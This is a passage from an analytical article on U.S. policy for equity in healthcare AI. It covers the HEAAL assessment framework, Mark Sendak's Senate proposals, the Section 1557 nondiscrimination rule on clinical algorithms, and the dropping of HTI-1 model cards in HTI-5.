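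A hospital would provide convincing evidence that HEAAL works if it changed or rejected a tool because of HEAAL and then saw a gap in care narrow, or at least not widen. NewYork-Presbyterian and PCCI both planned to apply HEAAL to their algorithms and publish the results. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Clinician Tool Flags Pregnant Patients at Risk for Postpartum Depression* reports that the hospital's model now runs inside its electronic records system. But the hospital had completed its own bias assessment before the 2023 workshop, so the model's adoption doesn't show that HEAAL works.

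UC Davis Health has applied a different framework to a model already in use, which predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits so that staff can offer patients help. The team met bimonthly for two years to create and implement its framework. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) therefore gives a sense of the labor involved, though it can't show whether HEAAL works.

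In the preprint, Kim's team set out to assess the resources a hospital would need to apply HEAAL, but they dropped that aim from the published paper, and neither version estimates the hours or dollars required. They say a hospital should apply HEAAL every time it considers an AI tool, even one that another hospital has already assessed, because the same tool could narrow inequities in one place and widen them in another. They also concede that hospitals can't apply all of it to every tool without significant support.

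In his answers to the senators, Sendak recommended that hospitals apply extra scrutiny only to high-risk uses, which seems more realistic. A small hospital could also begin with the steps that need little data science, such as asking which patients are at a disadvantage and planning what staff will do with the tool's output. Those steps alone would have revealed the problem in the missed-appointments case.

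Kim's team also worries that HEAAL could become a "rubber stamp". A hospital could choose the patients or analyses that make a tool look harmless, then advertise its commitment to equity. The team suggests that hospitals register their assessments publicly, as researchers register clinical trials, so outsiders can see when a hospital departs from its original plan. Sendak told the senators that the Partnership was building a public registry of AI tools, starting with one use at Duke. He knew of only one health care provider with a public inventory of its AI, the Department of Veterans Affairs.

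Cost could also discourage the most conscientious hospitals from using AI. Kim's team warns that without financial incentives, hospitals that want to avoid discrimination will forgo AI altogether, even when a tool could make care more equal.

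## What does he want from federal nondiscrimination rules?

Sendak wants the federal government to help hospitals pay for the work that its rules against biased algorithms require. He welcomed such rules in 2023, when regulators were still drafting them, and in 2024 he suggested that Medicare could require hospitals to adopt good practices for using AI. But he thinks most hospitals have neither the staff nor the technology to comply, and that Congress should help them get both, as it did with electronic health records.

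### What the 2024 rule requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, as nearly every hospital does. In August 2022 the civil rights office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a rule stating that the ban covers clinical algorithms. The office's director, Melanie Fontes Rainer, told Tradeoffs that the law already forbade such discrimination, but that hospitals needed to know they were responsible for the products they bought.

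The final rule of May 2024 uses a broader term, "patient care decision support tool", which covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte says in *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025) that the term does not cover scheduling software. The missed-appointments tool that HEAAL's developers discuss would therefore probably fall outside this part of the rule, even though it could worsen inequities.

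The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained hospitals' duties in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). Hospitals have been prohibited from discriminating through their use of these tools since July 5, 2024. Since May 1, 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

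One of the letter's examples is an older equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. It gives a higher estimate if the clinician selects "Black", so Black patients get fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital could learn of this from published research or by asking the vendor what inputs the tool uses. It could then switch to a newer equation that doesn't use race.

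The office prescribes no particular steps. In deciding whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider the hospital's size and resources, what was known about the tool at the time, whether the hospital used it as the developer intended, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. It would probably expect more of a large hospital with a health equity officer than of a small practice. But HHS declined to automatically protect hospitals that use a tool as intended, according to *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, an analysis by the advocacy group National Health Law Program.

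### How would the rule treat a delayed label?

Sendak's team at Duke feared that a sepsis model might alert late for Hispanic children because it learned from their late blood tests. If ethnicity is not among such a model's inputs, a hospital won't find the problem by fulfilling its duty to identify tools that use protected traits.

The model would probably use age, because normal heart rates fall as children grow. Using age would put the model on the hospital's list, and if the rule is read broadly, the hospital would then have to address any discrimination the tool might cause. But the civil rights office advises that age often has a legitimate clinical purpose and may not need extensive mitigation. A hospital could follow this advice and confirm that the model works for toddlers and teenagers without ever comparing alert times by ethnicity.

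NHeLP wanted the duty to cover every tool, because bias can arise whatever the inputs. It warned that hospitals might delete the protected traits and leave the discriminatory effect in place. One example in the office's letter, the pulse oximeter, does not use protected traits as inputs. This suggests that the office wanted hospitals to look beyond tools that do, but the rule's text does not clearly require it.

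The general ban on discrimination still applies, but it may not cover unintended harm. For race and national origin, Section 1557 relies on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. In July 2026 HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its Title VI regulations, meaning liability for practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. HHS did not mention Section 1557 in the announcement, so the consequences for algorithms are unclear. If the civil rights office requires intent, it would struggle to bring a case against a hospital that never noticed its late alerts. Sendak worries most about this kind of unintended bias.

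### Is the rule still in force?

McDermott Will & Schulte predicted in January 2025 that the Trump administration would probably revise or repeal the Section 1557 regulations entirely. The provision on decision support tools has survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts and confirms that the rest of the rule, including the provision on tools, remains in force.

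It is less clear whether anyone is enforcing the provision. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganized, leaving its intentions uncertain. In May 2026, the department announced a restructuring of its civil rights office. Fontes Rainer had said in 2023 that the office was already investigating uses of predictive analytics, but HHS does not appear to have announced any penalty under the provision.

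### Sendak's objection about money

In his best-known comment on the rules, Sendak told Tradeoffs in 2023 that he welcomed regulation to eliminate bias, but had not heard regulators acknowledge the resources it takes to find and monitor bias or promise to "make investments". He was speaking about several federal proposals together, none of which offered financial support. He made this comment and testified to the Senate before HHS issued the final Section 1557 rule, so he was not judging its final text in either case.

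The final rule partly meets his objection, because it requires less of hospitals with fewer resources. This is fair to the hospitals, but it doesn't help their patients. Suppose a large hospital and a small one buy the same biased tool. The large hospital's data scientists find the bias and correct it. The small hospital asks the vendor, hears of no problem and keeps using the tool. Both may have made reasonable efforts, but the small hospital's patients still get biased care. More money or outside help could enable the small hospital to correct the bias too.

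Carmel Shachar, who then directed a health law center at Harvard, feared that the proposed rule would be "so scary" that physicians would avoid AI altogether. Shachar and several industry leaders also thought that hospitals with fewer resources would struggle to comply without clear guidance. In its 2025 letter, the civil rights office partly addressed this concern by suggesting manageable steps, such as keeping an inventory of tools, training staff to override doubtful results and preferring vendors who disclose their inputs. Hospitals that take these steps have less to fear, but they can't be sure that the office will consider them enough.

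### What he proposed to the Senate

Sendak gave the Senate Finance Committee a more detailed plan in his 2024 testimony and written answers. Hospitals must meet certain conditions to participate in Medicare, and few can afford to leave the program. He suggested that these conditions could include adopting practices like those the Health AI Partnership publishes.

He also proposed that Congress require equity assessments for certain high-risk uses of AI, with incentives to offset their "significant costs". Organizations would publish part of the results. He recommended HEAAL, his own Partnership's procedure, for these assessments. Hospitals would also have to tell the public which high-risk tools they use, in a form that answers patients' questions. They would choose which tools to disclose by considering the risk of worsening inequities, the seriousness of the condition and the tool's influence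 on access to care. A childhood sepsis model would probably qualify for disclosure, whatever its inputs.

| | 2024 rule | Sendak's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Tools that use protected traits as inputs | High-risk tools |
| Work required | Reasonable efforts, with no set steps | Equity assessments, local tests and periodic audits |
| Public reporting | Not required | List of high-risk tools and part of the test results |
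| Federal support | None | Incentives, technical help, infrastructure and training |

Partial reporting would protect some commercial information, but Sendak did not specify which results hospitals should publish. If hospitals could choose, they might leave out the subgroup in which a tool performs worst.

Developers would also have to give clinicians and patients a way to report harm, publish periodic summaries of those reports, and immediately warn every hospital using a tool if they learned that it could hurt patients.

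Sendak wanted funding for the systems hospitals need to test AI, separate from payments for using it. At the Senate Finance Committee hearing where he testified, Peter Shen of Siemens Healthineers asked for at least five years of consistent Medicare payments for certain AI services. Such payments could encourage hospitals to adopt AI without giving them any more reason to check it for bias. Sendak told the committee that Medicare should adjust its payments if a tool stops being valuable at a particular hospital.

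He pointed out that when Medicare pays for each service, complications can bring in revenue, so a hospital may lose money by preventing them. Duke avoided this problem by using several of its tools in an accountable care organization, a group of providers that shares in the savings when it keeps patients healthier. The organization had paid for the technology and for specialists to review high-risk cases for more than eight years. But a bias check may not save any money, so this kind of arrangement is less likely to fund it.

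Sendak called requirements like these "guard rails" that help only the few organizations already on the AI "highway". Most hospitals have thin or negative margins and rely on their electronic record vendors for technical expertise. He wanted Congress to fund technical assistance, training for hospital leaders, and a system, separate from the health record, where hospitals could test and monitor many AI products at once.

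Compulsory equity assessments would need funding too. Sendak and colleagues acknowledged in June 2024 that most health care organizations might not be able to afford HEAAL.

### The comparison with electronic health records

Sendak cites as a precedent the federal program that helped doctors and hospitals buy electronic health records. Tradeoffs puts the investment at $35 billion. Congress also funded 62 regional extension centers, which helped practices and hospitals with few resources set up the new systems. Sendak admits the records are "far from perfect" but credits the program with spreading them across the country.

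This is good evidence that federal money can bring technology to hospitals that would otherwise struggle to afford it. But it is easier to confirm that a hospital uses electronic records than that it has properly checked an algorithm for bias, since hospitals had no agreed method for checking. The costs also differ, since a hospital must repeat its tests whenever it adopts a new tool or a vendor makes a major update.

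The program may also have made poorer hospitals more dependent on their records vendors, a problem Sendak now wants to solve. Buying these hospitals more software could increase that dependence, which is a good reason to fund training and independent help as well. His written testimony doesn't estimate what any of this would cost, so senators could not compare the cost with the likely benefits.

### Local or central testing?

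Before Senator Cassidy dismissed the idea that small rural hospitals could govern AI, he had considered alternatives and preferred specialist bodies such as the American College of Cardiology. Michelle Mello doubted that medical societies were fully capable of the work and preferred assurance labs.

In *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools*, Mello (2024) asked Congress to fund these labs and to require hospitals to vet AI tools themselves. Mello cites the federal rules on human subjects research, which led institutions to invest in ethics review, as a precedent for the requirement. Stanford's reviews of AI tools found overlooked risks with "just a small investment of effort", which suggests that some local vetting is affordable, though Stanford already employs the ethicists and data scientists who do it.

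Sendak replied to Cassidy that hospitals already govern the quality of their own care. They do, but with a lot of outside help. For example, the Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit, inspects hospitals to certify that they meet Medicare's conditions. Mello suggested a similar certification for AI. A small hospital might manage local oversight if somebody else wrote the standards and did the difficult statistics.

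Sendak's hub-and-spoke network would provide some of that help, and other hubs could step in if one went offline. He told senators that the Partnership would soon launch a Practice Network on this model. It drew on Project ECHO, a program from New Mexico that extends specialist expertise to places with few resources. The Practice Network had not launched when he testified, so he could not yet show that the approach worked for AI.

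He also argued that a central body with tight control over which products reach the market would slow innovation. That objection need not apply to Mello's labs, which could publish their results and let each hospital decide which products to use.

### Model Facts and the federal transparency rule

Labs and hospitals need to know what is in a tool before they can test it. Sendak says Duke was the first organization to use Model Facts labels, which are short summaries of AI tools, modeled on the nutrition labels on food. He told senators that the labels "laid the groundwork" for HTI-1, a federal transparency rule that HHS finalized in December 2023.

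HTI-1 applies to AI supplied through federally certified health records software, which HHS (2023) said supported care at more than 96 percent of hospitals. Since the start of 2025, developers have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool, including its intended use, training data, known risks and test results. These summaries are often called model cards. The California Attorney General (2026) argued that they can show whether a tool is likely to be biased, for example by describing the patients whose data trained it.

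The model card requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that wrote HTI-1, removed it in a new rule called HTI-5. ONC had planned to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). It eventually cut only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still dropped the model cards.

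*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post critical of the change, gives ONC's reasons for it. The agency found that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole, not just the model card change, to save $1.55 billion.

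The finding about clinicians is awkward for Sendak because he designed Model Facts for them. Shachar had predicted the difficulty in 2023, pointing out that most clinicians aren't data scientists and wouldn't know what to do with the information. Shachar wanted developers to publish the information so that independent researchers could look for bias.

But Sendak had also told Senator Mark Warner that clinicians, hospital committees and patients need different documents. A committee deciding whether to buy a tool has time to study its training data, but a doctor in the middle of a shift doesn't. Some people who objected to HTI-5 made the same point, and Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. ONC could have kept the information for committees without expecting clinicians to read it.

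Developers can also disclose a lot about their algorithms and still sell them. Sendak told Warner that companies had licensed Duke's algorithms and were selling them even though Duke had published Model Facts for each one.

ONC's argument from the nondiscrimination rule is weak because hospitals need information from developers to comply with that rule. They can't easily identify tools that use race or disability as an input if the vendor won't tell them. The civil rights office may also consider what a developer disclosed when it judges a hospital's efforts, so it could expect less of hospitals if developers disclose less. Many decision support tools also fall outside FDA review. Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the 31 items, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital that depends on its records vendor has little power to insist.
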